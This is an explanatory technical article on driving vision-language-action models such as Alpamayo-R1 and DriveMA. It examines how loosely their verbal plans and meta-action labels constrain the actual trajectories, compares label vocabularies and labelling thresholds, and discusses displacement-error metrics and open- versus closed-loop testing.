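# Verbal driving plans and the trajectories they leave open

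## How a driving model states a plan and turns it into motion

A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and outputs both language and motion. The language, called the reasoning trace, usually comes first and briefly describes what is on the road, what the car will do next and why. The motion is a trajectory, a list of the positions the car should occupy at fixed times over the next few seconds. The list also determines the car's speed. For example, if the positions are one metre apart and the times are a tenth of a second apart, the car should travel at ten metres per second. Some models also output a meta-action, a short label for a stretch of driving, such as "decelerate" or "left lane change".

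Suppose a car is coming up a slip road and its model writes "yield, then merge left". The plan settles the order of the manoeuvres and the direction of the merge, but not how hard the car brakes, how long it waits, which gap it enters or how fast it is going when it does. Those quantities are in the trajectory, and whether the car collides depends on them. How tightly the plan constrains them depends partly on its wording and partly on what other inputs the network that produces the trajectory receives.

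### From camera images to acceleration and curvature

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a driving model that goes from input to motion in a sequence of four parts: images, the car's own recent motion, a reasoning trace, and a trajectory. Each part is conditioned on all the parts before it.

In NVIDIA's experiments, the images come from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and the motion history covers the previous two seconds. A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model, Cosmos-Reason, takes these tokens, the motion history and, optionally, a route instruction, and writes the trace one token at a time. A typical line from a construction site is "Ego is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers", where "ego" is the car.

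A smaller network, which NVIDIA calls the action expert, then produces the trajectory: 64 waypoints at ten per second, so 6.4 seconds of driving. Each waypoint has a forward position, a sideways position and a heading. The network does not output these directly, however. For each tenth of a second it outputs two numbers, an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ* (one divided by the turning radius), and fixed equations convert the numbers into positions. With Δt = 0.1 s, speed *v* and heading *θ*, one step runs as follows:

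- new speed: v′ = v + a·Δt
- new heading: θ′ = θ + κ·(v·Δt + ½·a·Δt²), which is the curvature times the distance covered
- new forward position: x′ = x + ½·Δt·(v·cos θ + v′·cos θ′), and the same with sines for the sideways position

A car moving straight ahead at 10 m/s with an acceleration of −1 m/s² has slowed to 9.9 m/s after one step of 0.1 seconds and has moved 0.995 m. NVIDIA chose this form because noise in recorded positions hampered training on raw coordinates, and because the equations give a path that changes smoothly. They prevent sudden sideways jumps but not late braking. Each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences add up. An extra 0.1 m/s², too little for a passenger to notice, puts the car two metres further along after 6.4 seconds.

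The action expert arrives at its 128 numbers (64 accelerations, 64 curvatures) by a method called flow matching. It starts from random noise and moves the numbers towards a plausible set of controls in a few small steps, ten by default and five in the version that NVIDIA timed. Each step has the form

a(t+δ) = a(t) + δ·**v**(a(t), o, Reason)

Here a(t) is the full set of controls partway through the process, δ is the step size, and **v** is the direction of change that the network computes. The observations *o* are the images and past motion, and "Reason" is the trace.

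### What the trajectory depends on besides the words

The function in the equation takes both the trace and the observations as arguments. In the network, both reach the action expert through the key-value cache. This cache holds the internal vectors that a language model stores as it processes each token, so that later computations can use them. The action expert receives the vectors for the images, the past motion and the text together, so it never receives the text without the observations.

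The decoder needs more than the word "yield", which should mean gentle braking for a lorry sixty metres away and hard braking for a cyclist at ten. Because it also uses other inputs, the same sentence can produce different motion. The architecture does not guarantee that the action expert gives the trace more weight than the motion history when they conflict. The random starting point adds more variation, so two runs with the same images and trace can end in different trajectories. NVIDIA uses this variation when it draws six candidate plans per scene in its tests.

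A simpler design drops the separate decoder. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a general vision-language model answer in two turns. In the first turn, the model writes a label with a lengthwise and a sideways part, such as "accelerate" and "straight". In the second, it writes five pairs of coordinates as ordinary text, one for each of the next five seconds. Because the label comes directly before the coordinates in the same conversation, one might expect the motion to follow the words more closely.

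The verbal plan only loosely constrains the trajectory, because the model still has all its other inputs in the second turn: three camera images, the current speed and acceleration, and four seconds of past positions. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a light that has turned green. Before its final round of training, their model wrote "accelerate" and then gave coordinates that left the car almost where it stood. The position history is the likely cause, since four seconds of standing still strongly suggest that the next five will look the same, and one word did not outweigh that. A single chosen example cannot show how common the failure is, but it shows that a model can write the right label, receive it as input, and still output motion that does not follow it. Zheng and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for agreement between label and path, and in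 the same scene the new trajectory had the car moving off.

The two designs also differ in how much of the motion they specify. One gives five points spaced one second apart, which fix the average speed over each second and leave the motion in between to the software that follows the path. The other, Alpamayo-R1, specifies the motion every tenth of a second.

### Where the design came from

The order of label, explanation and path goes back to *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a system from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto. Its vision-language model describes the scene, analyses the important objects, and then plans in three stages: a sequence of meta-actions, a "decision description", and waypoints. The decision description adds a subject (the pedestrian, signal or lane concerned) and a duration to the action, so it already gives some information about timing. The waypoints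 are written as text, as in DriveMA. Tian and colleagues found such models slow and imprecise about space, so in a second version, DriveVLM-Dual, a conventional planner refines the trajectory at a higher rate. The car follows this refined path, which the language model has neither written nor described.

Later systems changed different parts of this process. AutoVLA (2025) put reasoning and action into a single sequence and varied how much it reasoned. DriveMA dropped the prose and kept the label. Alpamayo-R1 kept the prose, tied each reasoning trace to an explicit driving decision and its causes, and replaced written coordinates with the action expert. Speed was one reason for using the action expert, which takes about 9 milliseconds to produce a trajectory on NVIDIA's hardware, compared with 222 milliseconds to write the same trajectory token by token.

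NVIDIA has since renamed the model, and its research site now lists the paper as *Alpamayo 1*. The weights appeared on 3 December 2025, according to the model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025). Alpamayo 1.5 followed on 19 March 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026), and accepts spoken-style commands such as "turn left in 200m". NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* presents these commands as a way to steer the trajectory. The newest version listed in NVIDIA's *LLM Info* is Alpamayo 2 Super, with weights released on 4 August 2026. Its language model has 32 billion parameters, roughly four times as many as the first one, but NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) gives the action expert 2.3 billion, the same as before. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also lists surround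 cameras and explicit meta-actions among the changes. As in the 2025 model, a large network writes text and a small one turns the large network's internal state into motion.

### Displacement error

Researchers most often grade a trajectory by its distance from the path a human driver took in the same scene. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions, averaged over all waypoints. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last waypoint.

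Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) measure the size of a deviation from the human driver's trajectory but not its direction, and they don't account for other vehicles. For example, if the human driver was 10 m ahead after one second and 20 m ahead after two, and the model plans 11 m and 23 m, the planned positions are off by 1 m and 3 m, so the ADE is 2 m and the FDE is 3 m. A plan of 9 m and 17 m gets the same scores, although that car is falling behind and the other is closing on whatever is in front. A plan that keeps the human's pace but drifts 1 m and then 3 m to the left also gets the same scores, although on most roads that drift would take the car into the next lane.

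Published figures often use a more lenient variant, minADE₆, for which the model draws six trajectories and only the one nearest to the recording counts. The smallest Alpamayo-R1, with half a billion parameters, had a minADE₆ of 0.955 m over six seconds without route information, but when NVIDIA scored the most likely of six trajectories from a model of the same size and type, the ADE was 2.12 m. The two tests may not match in every detail, so the comparison is rough. A car can drive only one trajectory, and it has no recording of a human driver to help it choose among the six. DriveMA's scores come from one trajectory per scene, and its two-billion-parameter version has an ADE of 2.6 m over five seconds on Waymo's public test of difficult scenes.

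NVIDIA also used minADE₆ to test whether writing a trace helps. It fine-tuned three copies of the small model and tested them on challenging scenes. The copy that output only trajectories scored 0.994 m, the copy that wrote meta-actions first scored 0.928 m, and the copy that wrote full traces scored 0.868 m. So training the model to put its plan into words brought its best trajectory closer to the human one. The comparison doesn't show why. The words may guide the action expert during driving, or learning to write them may have improved the internal state that the action expert would receive even without them.

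### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

All the errors above come from open-loop tests, in which the model plans from a recording and a program compares the plan with what happened next. The plan cannot change what happens in the recording. NVIDIA's developer guide to Alpamayo 2 Super gives the example of a lane change, in which the neighbouring vehicle keeps to its recorded path even if the model's car is now in the way. A closed-loop test carries out the planned action in a simulator, renders what the cameras would see from the new position, and has the model plan again from there. Errors can then build on each other as they do on a road.

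The loop is not always fully closed. In the tests of Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim computed new camera views as the car moved, but the other vehicles and pedestrians still followed their recorded paths. This matters a good deal for a merge, because a simulated driver who never reacts will not brake to let the car in, as many people would, or speed up to shut it out, as some do. NVIDIA has since released a learned traffic model whose vehicles respond. Researchers also use the term "closed-loop" differently. Zheng and colleagues apply it to their scores on the NAVSIM benchmark, though the NAVSIM paper's title describes the benchmark as non-reactive.

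Across 75 difficult scenes of twenty seconds each, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11%, against 17% for the version without traces. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA describes this in its abstract as a 25% reduction, but one percentage point of 75 scenes is less than one scene, and the stated uncertainties are two and three points. The distance driven between at-fault incidents hardly changed (0.86 km against 0.87 km). The traces, or the training that came with them, seem to have helped the car stay on the road. The test gives little evidence either way on whether they helped it keep clear of other traffic, which is where the effects of a merge's gap and timing would show.

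Open-loop and closed-loop results can also diverge. Alpamayo 2 Super has more than three times the parameters of Alpamayo 1.5, but its open-loop minADE₆ is only 5 mm better (0.911 m versus 0.916 m). Its closed-loop AlpaSim score is about 10% higher (1.50 versus 1.37), though the uncertainties overlap.

### What someone reading the trace has in hand

The Alpamayo-R1 paper lists "the potential for runtime safety cross-checks and monitoring" among the advantages of written reasoning. A trace-reading monitor is a person or program that judges a driving model's safety from its reasoning trace. In NVIDIA's timing runs, the trace was 40 tokens long, perhaps thirty words. Generating it took 70 of the cycle's 99 milliseconds, and generating the trajectory took the last nine. A monitor therefore has the trace slightly before the trajectory exists. It does not have the stored vectors the action expert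 works from, the random numbers the expert starts with, or the 128 controls the expert outputs.

If the monitor relies on a meta-action, the source of the label also matters. In DriveMA the coordinates follow the label in the same conversation, so the monitor has the label on which the trajectory was conditioned. NVIDIA's example code for Alpamayo 2 Super uses one call to get a trajectory with its trace and another to get a meta-action with a separate trace. Both calls involve some random sampling, so the meta-action describes something the model would do in that scene, but the trajectory from the first call may be different. NVIDIA suggests that an evaluator can check whether the geometry of a trajectory agrees with the stated intent, but this requires the trajectory as well as the text. A monitor that has only "yield, then merge left" must infer the braking and the gap from what those words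 normally mean.

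## What driving vocabularies can and cannot express

A written plan for a merge could state how hard, when and for how long the car will brake or accelerate, which road user it is responding to, and how large a gap it will leave. Whether a model can express these details depends largely on the vocabulary its developers trained it to use, which most developers fix in advance as a list of labels. Longitudinal labels describe speed and the distance to whatever is ahead, and lateral labels describe movement across the road.

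### The label sets side by side

Tian and colleagues count 17 categories of meta-action in DriveVLM, but their appendix names 15. Eight concern speed (from "speed up" and "slow down rapidly" to "wait" and "reverse"), three concern turning, and four concern changing lane or shifting slightly to one side. The list in one of the appendix's prompts adds "speed up rapidly". Neither list includes "yield". Most scenes in their dataset need a sequence of two or three meta-actions. The decision description adds slots for a subject and a duration.

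NVIDIA uses two vocabularies in *Alpamayo-R1*. For the reasoning traces, an annotator picks from a closed list of "driving decisions", seven longitudinal and eight lateral. The second vocabulary has fourteen low-level labels, such as "gentle decelerate", "strong decelerate" and "sharp steer left", which a program assigns to every tenth of a second of recorded driving. NVIDIA uses these labels to find moments worth annotating and, during training, to compare a trace with a trajectory.

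*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes a plan and can then explain in a short paragraph what is wrong with it and write a corrected plan. The plan has three channels: longitudinal ("accelerate", "decelerate", "keep speed", "wait", "reverse"), lateral ("straight", "left turn", "right turn") and lane ("keep lane", or a lane change to either side). In each channel, the model divides the next 6.4 seconds into intervals and gives each interval one label.

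DriveMA, by Zheng and colleagues, has the shortest plans. Each plan has one of four longitudinal labels ("stop", "decelerate", "keep", "accelerate") and one of ten lateral labels for the whole five seconds. The lateral labels cover going straight, following the lane, turning, changing lane, shifting slightly, reversing and turning around.

| Vocabulary | How hard | From when | For how long | Relative to whom | With what gap |
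|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues: meta-actions (17 categories) | "rapidly" or not | order only | no | no | no |
| Tian and colleagues: decision description | no slot | duration slot | duration slot | subject slot | no slot |
| *Alpamayo-R1*: driving decisions (7 + 8) | no | no | no | type of road user | "safe" or "usable" |
| *Alpamayo-R1*: low-level labels (7 + 7) | "gentle" or "strong" | to 0.1 s | to 0.1 s | no | no |
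| Peng and colleagues: timed labels (5 + 3 + 3) | no | to 0.1 s | to 0.1 s | no | no |
| Zheng and colleagues: one label pair (4 + 10) | no | no | no | no | no |

No row has an entry in every column, and no vocabulary gives a gap as a number. The table covers only the labels and slots. The free text around them sometimes adds more detail.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot-4K*, also use discrete labels for driving behaviour, in a benchmark built from online driving videos. They test the label and the trajectory as separate tasks, and a model's two scores can be far apart. One version of ReasonDrive, a driving model that they fine-tuned on their data, scored 11 out of 100 for naming the right behaviour and 98 out of 100 on average displacement error, where a higher score means a path closer to the recorded one. Because the tasks are separate, the model's answer about behaviour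 may have played no part in its path. Even so, a model can evidently plan a path close to the recorded one without being able to name the manoeuvre.

### How hard and for how long

Some vocabularies can express how strong a maneuver is, but only at two levels. DriveVLM can write "slow down" or "slow down rapidly", and NVIDIA's program can assign "gentle decelerate" or "strong decelerate". The program must have some cut-off between gentle and strong, but the label shows only which side of it the car's deceleration fell on.

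Tian and colleagues also blur the two steps when they score a plan. They ask GPT-4 to list sequences similar in meaning to the human annotator's, then score the model's answer against whichever sequence fits it best. In their overtaking example, "speed up" and "speed up rapidly" are both acceptable. In another, GPT-4 lists "slow down rapidly" as an alternative to "slow down", and even "change lane to the right" as an alternative to "shift slightly to the right".

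This scoring method also penalises missing manoeuvres more than missing speed instructions. A model loses a full point for leaving out "turn left" but half a point for leaving out "slow down", "wait" or "go straight slowly", because Tian and colleagues regard these three as closer to an attitude than an action. This is reasonable for a test of overall strategy, where a cautious driver and a brisk one may both be right, but it makes a high score weak evidence that the model chose the right strength of braking.

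The timed labels of Peng and colleagues are much better at specifying timing. In the example plan in their prompt, the car keeps its speed until 0.9 seconds and then accelerates until 6.4 seconds, while a left lane change runs from the start to 4.4 seconds. A reader knows to a tenth of a second when the acceleration begins, but not how strong it is. The plan allows an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², which would add 2.75 m/s to the car's speed over those 5.5 seconds, as well as one of 2 m/s², which would add 11 m/s.

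DriveVLM's duration slot takes ordinary language and can hold either a length of time or a starting time, but it is sometimes left empty. For a snow-covered road, the annotated decision description is "Continue to move forward cautiously at a slow speed," which gives no duration, speed figure or subject. In DriveMA's default setting, one longitudinal label covers the full five seconds, so it can't show that the car will brake for a second and then accelerate.

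### Which road user

DriveVLM has a subject slot for this, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* goes into more detail. Before choosing a decision, its annotators list the scene's "critical components", the things that caused the decision. For a road user, they can record the type, the position relative to the car (in its path, to the left or right, oncoming, on a crosswalk) and the motion (stopped, slowing, crossing, at risk of cutting in). The paper describes the list as open-ended, so an annotator could add that a cyclist is twelve metres away, but the suggested attributes are all categories rather than distances or speeds.

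Peng and colleagues' labels cannot describe other road users. The model can mention a pedestrian only in an optional paragraph of self-criticism, which its four main versions wrote in 8% to 22% of responses. Without that paragraph, the reader sees only "decelerate" with a start and an end, and has to work out from the scene what the car is slowing for.

### Safe gaps and usable gaps

Only NVIDIA's driving decisions mention gaps. *Alpamayo-R1* defines "lead obstacle following" as "maintain a safe time gap to the lead entity". The lead entity is the nearest road user in the car's path moving with the same flow of traffic. A time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, so at 20 m/s a one-second gap is 20 metres and a two-second gap is 40 metres. The definition specifies which road user to follow and measures the gap in time, but does not specify how long the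 gap should be beyond calling it "safe".

"Gap-searching" is the decision for merges and lane changes, in which the car adjusts its speed "to match the target stream or create a usable gap". Whether a gap is usable depends on its length, the speeds of the vehicles at either end and how fast the car can accelerate, but the definition mentions none of these. It also doesn't specify which gap to use. A car on a slip road beside a lorry could accelerate and join ahead of it or brake and join behind it. Both manoeuvres count as "gap-searching", though only one needs the lorry driver to leave room.

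None of the fifteen definitions contains a number, and four of the seven longitudinal ones do not specify whether the car speeds up or slows down. "Set speed tracking" means maintaining or reaching a target speed, "speed adaptation" means adjusting speed for curves, ramps and the like, and "lead obstacle following" and "gap-searching" can each require speeding up or slowing down. Only the definitions of overtaking, yielding and stopping specify which. The lateral definitions also leave details open. A nudge is meant "to increase clearance" around a hazard, by an unstated amount, and a car that abandons a manoeuvre returns to the centre of its lane "when safe".

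The word "safe" may well be accurate in the training data, because NVIDIA's human annotators discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving before they label the rest. By the time they record "lead obstacle following", a person has already judged the gap acceptable. When a model describes its own trajectory in the same terms, nobody has checked the gap it is about to leave. Even in the training data, the filter is a step in the human procedure, and NVIDIA says humans verified roughly a tenth of the data.

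### One decision per channel

NVIDIA calls its annotation scheme Chain of Causation. Each recorded clip lasts 20 seconds, and annotation starts with the choice of a keyframe, usually half a second before the car changes what it is doing. The annotator looks for causes only in the two seconds before the keyframe, so that the trace can't include events the driver had not yet seen. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and records the first longitudinal decision and the first lateral decision, or "None" if there isn't one, and writes a sentence or two connecting the decisions to their causes. GPT-5 annotates most of the data through a similar procedure, using the video, the car's trajectory and the low-level labels as input.

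Suppose an annotator applies this to the car on the slip road, which brakes for two seconds to let a lorry pass, holds its speed for one second, and then accelerates into the space behind the lorry. The longitudinal decision is "yield" and the lateral one is "merge". Labels in separate channels have no order, so only the prose can supply the "then" in "yield, then merge left". The prose must also supply "left", because the definition of a merge, unlike those of a turn or a lane change, doesn't specify a side. "Gap-searching" might suit the acceleration, but the longitudinal channel already holds "yield", so the acceleration has no label of its own.

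The car joins the traffic during the acceleration. The low-level labels, assigned every tenth of a second, would show this as about two seconds of "decelerate", one second of "maintain speed" and then a period of "accelerate", with each deceleration or acceleration marked gentle or strong. *Alpamayo-R1* similarly breaks a left lane change into "steer left", a brief "steer right" to straighten the car and "go straight", often with gentle acceleration followed by a steady speed. One decision in the annotation therefore covers several distinct motions.

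A trace can describe what the car does after its first decision, but the scheme doesn't require it. At an all-way stop, one version of the model wrote that the car would stop and yield, and that afterwards "ego accelerates and continues straight". In the reference trace for that scene, the car is likely to proceed once two other vehicles have crossed. If a trace ends at "yield", a reader can't tell whether the car will do nothing else within six seconds or whether the model left out later actions because the annotators tended to.

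### Labels of motion and labels of purpose

A program can assign the label "decelerate" from the car's recorded speeds alone, because the label describes only motion. "Yield" also describes the purpose of the motion. NVIDIA defines it as slowing or stopping to concede priority to particular road users, such as pedestrians, cross-traffic or emergency vehicles, so applying it requires knowing who else is there and how the car is responding to them.

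A label that describes a car's motion doesn't imply a purpose. If a car is braking, the reason could be any of NVIDIA's seven longitudinal decisions except accelerating to overtake. The car might be returning to a lower target speed, keeping its distance from the car ahead, slowing for a bend, dropping back to find a gap, yielding, or stopping at a red light.

The same problem arises with steering. Zheng and colleagues derive their labels from recorded trajectories, and they found that a path that curves left may be a left turn, a left lane change, or a car following a bend in its lane. Their rules narrow the choice to a few candidates, and a second step uses three camera images to pick one. In NVIDIA's list, a car that crosses a lane line to get around an obstacle is making an "out-of-lane nudge" if it returns to its lane and a "lane change" if it stays in the new one, but the two paths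 can be identical for the first second or two.

A purpose doesn't imply a particular motion either. A car already stopped at a line while a cyclist crosses is yielding, but its speed doesn't change. *Alpamayo-R1* has a category of clips called "yield to VRUs" (vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists). The keyframe for these clips comes half a second before the car starts to "decelerate or nudge", so the category includes cars that move aside without braking.

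Most vocabularies in the table consist mainly of motion labels, and NVIDIA's driving decisions are the clear exception. DriveVLM is a partial exception because its subject slot can name the road user that "slow down" leaves out. Peng and colleagues give the change from "accelerate toward the intersection" to "decelerate early and yield" as an example of a successful revision, but their label set has no "yield", so the corrected plan can contain only "decelerate" and perhaps "wait", with times attached.

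A label of purpose is useful even to a reader who mainly cares about speed, because it often indicates what will end the action. A car that slows for a bend should speed up after the bend, and a car that slows for a lorry should speed up after the lorry has gone by. "Decelerate" gives no hint of which to expect. But a label of purpose doesn't indicate when the action will end or how much room the car will then have. Timed labels can put the end of the braking at 2.1 seconds, but they don't indicate whether the lorry will have passed by then. A plan with both would let a reader check one against the other. None of these label sets combines them, although DriveVLM's decision description could if the annotator filled in every slot.

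### What a closed list makes precise

NVIDIA drew up its list of decisions in response to faults it saw in earlier datasets of driving explanations. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that many traces in those datasets contained vague advice of the form "the ego vehicle should be cautious and watch out for" something, without stating what the car would do. In others, sunny weather or a wide road was listed as a cause, though neither explained the car's behaviour, and some included events that had not yet happened at the time of the decision. Annotators using NVIDIA's list must choose one of fifteen decisions or "None". NVIDIA argues that the list corresponds directly to low-level trajectories and removes vague descriptions of driving behaviour.

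The argument holds for decisions. "Be cautious" is compatible with nearly any trajectory, whereas "nudge left within the lane" excludes turning, stopping at a line, changing lanes and moving right. If two annotators disagree about whether a clip shows a nudge, an auditor can settle it. If they had described the clip in free text, they might not have been talking about the same thing.

The list makes much less difference to how quantities are expressed. One trace that NVIDIA reprints to show common faults includes the advice "to maintain a safe distance from the police car and other vehicles". NVIDIA's own definition uses the phrase "safe time gap to the lead entity", which is better because it refers to one vehicle and takes the car's speed into account. But neither phrase gives a number, so a model that follows half a second behind the lead vehicle could produce either one.

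The missing quantities were available when the traces were written. The annotators' software plots the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle and draws boxes around obstacles, and GPT-5 receives the recorded trajectory. The scheme has no field for these quantities, which fits its stated aim of including only what bears on the decision. It also fits the design of the model, in which the trace gives the reasons and leaves the numbers to the trajectory. This division works well for training, but a person or program that sees only the trace lacks the figures needed to judge whether the gap is safe.

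NVIDIA's check of its annotations has the same limit. NVIDIA had GPT-5 grade traces for 2,000 samples by answering true-or-false questions about whether the driving decision was right, whether the causes were present, and whether they explained the decision. GPT-5 agreed with human graders 92% of the time, and the structured traces scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on cause and effect. But a trace that named the right lorry and the right decision could pass all of these questions whether the car left a gap of four metres or forty metres.

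## How many trajectories fit the same words

A label such as "decelerate" has an exact meaning when a program assigns it by comparing the trajectory with fixed thresholds. Anyone who knows the thresholds can calculate how much two trajectories can differ and still get the same label. Zheng and colleagues published the thresholds for DriveMA, and most of the numbers below come from those thresholds.

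### Labelling rules as functions

A labelling rule is a fixed procedure that assigns a meta-action to a trajectory. Mathematically, it is a function L that takes a trajectory τ and returns one label, L(τ). The function is many-to-one. DriveMA has 4 × 10 = 40 possible pairs of labels, while positions and speeds vary continuously, so infinitely many trajectories have to share a label. The trajectories that get the label m form a set:

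S(m) = { τ : L(τ) = m }

Suppose the trajectory changes from τ to τ′. The change is a within-label deviation if L(τ′) = L(τ), in which case the stated plan describes the new trajectory as accurately as the old one. It is a label-crossing deviation if L(τ′) ≠ L(τ), in which case the new trajectory contradicts the plan. Someone who has just the label m, and trusts that the trajectory matches it, knows only that the trajectory is in S(m).

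DriveMA uses camera images to help label curved paths, so those labels depend on the scene as well as the trajectory. Even within a single scene, many trajectories share each label.

### "Keep" from 15 m/s

DriveMA's longitudinal label depends mainly on the slope k of the car's speed over the five seconds of the plan, in m/s². Unless the car is almost stationary throughout, the rule is:

- "decelerate" if k ≤ −0.448
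- "keep" if −0.448 < k < 0.429
- "accelerate" if k ≥ 0.429

Zheng and colleagues got these cut-offs by sorting the slopes of their training trajectories into three clusters and taking the boundaries between them.

A car initially travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with constant acceleration a covers 75 + 12.5a metres in five seconds. At the lower edge of "keep", it covers 69.4 m and ends at 12.8 m/s. At the upper edge, it covers 80.4 m and ends at 17.1 m/s. The end positions therefore span about 11 m, more than two car lengths.

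The range is wider if the acceleration varies, because the slope reduces the whole speed profile to one number. Suppose the car slows evenly from 15 to 10 m/s in the first half of the window and returns evenly to 15 m/s in the second half. The braking and acceleration, both at 2 m/s², cancel out, so the slope is zero and the label is "keep". The car averages 12.5 m/s and covers 62.5 m. A car that instead speeds up to 20 m/s and returns to 15 m/s also gets "keep", but it covers 87.5 m, which is 25 m farther.

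Zheng and colleagues don't state how they fit the slope, but for these two cars the usual methods agree. The difference between the first and last speeds is zero, and so is the slope of a least-squares line. If the line is fitted to the average speeds v₁ to v₅ in the five successive seconds, its slope is

k = (−2v₁ − v₂ + v₄ + 2v₅) / 10

The car that slows to 10 m/s has average speeds of 14, 12, 10.5, 12 and 14 m/s, which give k = 0. The formula doesn't include v₃, the speed in the third second, so with this fit the car could be much slower in the middle of the window and still count as "keeping" its speed.

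The car on the slip road that yields to a lorry and merges behind it has a similar speed profile. If it starts at 15 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds, holds its speed for one and accelerates at 2 m/s² for two, its average speeds in each second are 14, 12, 11, 12 and 14 m/s, and the slope is again zero. A car that yields and then merges can therefore count as keeping its speed in DriveMA's vocabulary.

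### "Decelerate" in front of a crossing

The slope for "decelerate" has no lower limit. If a car travelling at 15 m/s is 40 m from a pedestrian crossing and has a constant slope of −0.5, just past the threshold, it reaches the crossing after 2.8 seconds at √(15² − 2 × 0.5 × 40) ≈ 13.6 m/s, or 49 km/h. With a constant slope of −3, it halts after 37.5 m, just short of the crossing. Both trajectories are labelled "decelerate". Even the car that halts doesn't get "stop", because DriveMA reserves that label for cars whose speed never exceeds 1.333 m/s and whose path is no longer than 1.957 m over the whole window.

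The label doesn't specify when the car brakes either. A car could hold 15 m/s for four seconds and then brake to 10 m/s in the fifth. By the formula above, its slope is −0.5, so it is labeled "decelerate", but it is already 20 m past the crossing when it starts to brake.

Here are the examples in order of distance covered, with slopes from the least-squares formula:

| Speed over five seconds, starting at 15 m/s | Slope (m/s²) | Label | Distance (m) | Final speed (m/s) |
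|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises to 20, returns to 15 | 0 | keep | 87.5 | 15 |
| rises steadily | just under 0.429 | keep | 80.4 | 17.1 |
| constant | 0 | keep | 75.0 | 15 |
| constant for four seconds, then falls to 10 | −0.5 | decelerate | 72.5 | 10 |
| falls steadily | just above −0.448 | keep | 69.4 | 12.8 |
| falls steadily | −0.5 | decelerate | 68.8 | 12.5 |
| falls to 10, returns to 15 | 0 | keep | 62.5 | 15 |
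| falls steadily to 0 | −3 | decelerate | 37.5 | 0 |
| falls to 0 in 2.5 seconds, stays there | −3 | decelerate | 18.8 | 0 |

The two labels are interleaved when the cars are ordered by how far they will go, so a reader can't use the labels to rank them by distance. The labels don't rank the cars by speed at the crossing either. The "keep" car that dips to 10 m/s reaches the crossing at 11.6 m/s, slower than the "decelerate" car with a constant slope of −0.5. The cars in the last two rows have the same label and slope, but one needs twice the distance of the other to stop.

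The size of a deviation also doesn't reliably indicate whether it crosses a label boundary. Constant slopes of −0.447 and −0.449 lead to positions only 2.5 cm apart after five seconds, but the first trajectory is labeled "keep" and the second "decelerate". Among the "decelerate" cars in the table, the end positions are up to 54 m apart. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may be noisy for ambiguous cases near the boundaries. *Commit2Drive* (2026), which describes another driving model with four speed decisions, computes the signed distance between a speed profile and the boundary of a decision. Unlike the label alone, this distance would distinguish a marginal "decelerate" from a clear one.

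### "Straight" and the edge of the lane

DriveMA labels a path "straight" if the heading changes by no more than 15° overall, the car never moves as much as 1.5 m sideways, and it finishes within 0.75 m of its original line. If it finishes further out, the label becomes a slight shift to the left or right.

The significance of a 0.75 m offset depends on the lane's width. In a 3.5 m lane, a centred car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m of free space on each side. A final offset of 0.75 m leaves it 5 cm from the line. Before then, it may move out by almost 1.5 m, which puts its side about 0.7 m into the next lane, as long as it comes most of the way back within the five seconds. In a 3 m lane, the free space is 0.55 m, and even the permitted final offset puts the car 20 cm over the line. If a cyclist or an oncoming van is close to that line, a car on a path that is "straight" under the rule can hit them.

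The rule measures these offsets from the car's position at the start of the window, not from the centre of the lane. A car that starts half a metre left of centre has only 0.3 m of free space on that side, but the rule still lets it move another 0.75 m left. Small drifts can also add up. A car that moves 0.7 m left in each of two successive windows counts as "straight" both times but ends 1.4 m to the left of where it began.

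### The same word under other rules

These figures apply only to DriveMA. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Li Auto model whose labelling rule compares the car's speeds at the start and end of a three-second window. A moving car "maintains speed" unless the two differ by more than 15% of the starting speed or 0.5 m/s, whichever is larger. At a starting speed of 15 m/s, the permitted change is 2.25 m/s. A car that stops is labelled "stopping", a label DriveMA doesn't have.

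In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) define "maintain the current speed" as a mean acceleration of up to 0.6 m/s² in either direction at average speeds up to 60 km/h, and up to 1.2 m/s² at higher speeds. A car that slows at 1 m/s² is therefore "decelerating slightly" if it averages 59 km/h and "maintaining" its speed if it averages 61 km/h. The mean acceleration is the last speed minus the first, divided by the time between them, so a car could stop completely in between and still be "maintaining" its speed if it returned to its original speed by the end.

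Wang and colleagues' ScenePilot-4K has the narrowest band, counting anything beyond 0.15 m/s² as accelerating or braking. The table shows how each rule classifies a car that starts at 15 m/s and slows at a constant 0.5 m/s².

| Labelling rule | Window | Steady acceleration that counts as holding speed (m/s²) | Label at −0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 5 s | −0.448 to 0.429 | decelerate |
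| Jing and colleagues | 3 s | −0.75 to 0.75 | maintain speed |
| Wagner and colleagues | 3 s, then 2 s | −0.6 to 0.6 | maintain the current speed |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 s | −0.15 to 0.15 | braking |

Under two of the rules, the car is slowing down, and under the other two it is holding its speed. A rule with a narrow speed band can still be loose in other respects. ScenePilot-4K, for example, defines "go straight" by heading alone, with a limit of 8° and no limit on sideways movement. A car doing 15 m/s can move 3.5 m sideways into the next lane over four seconds while pointing no more than about 7° away from the road's direction, so a complete lane change can count as going straight.

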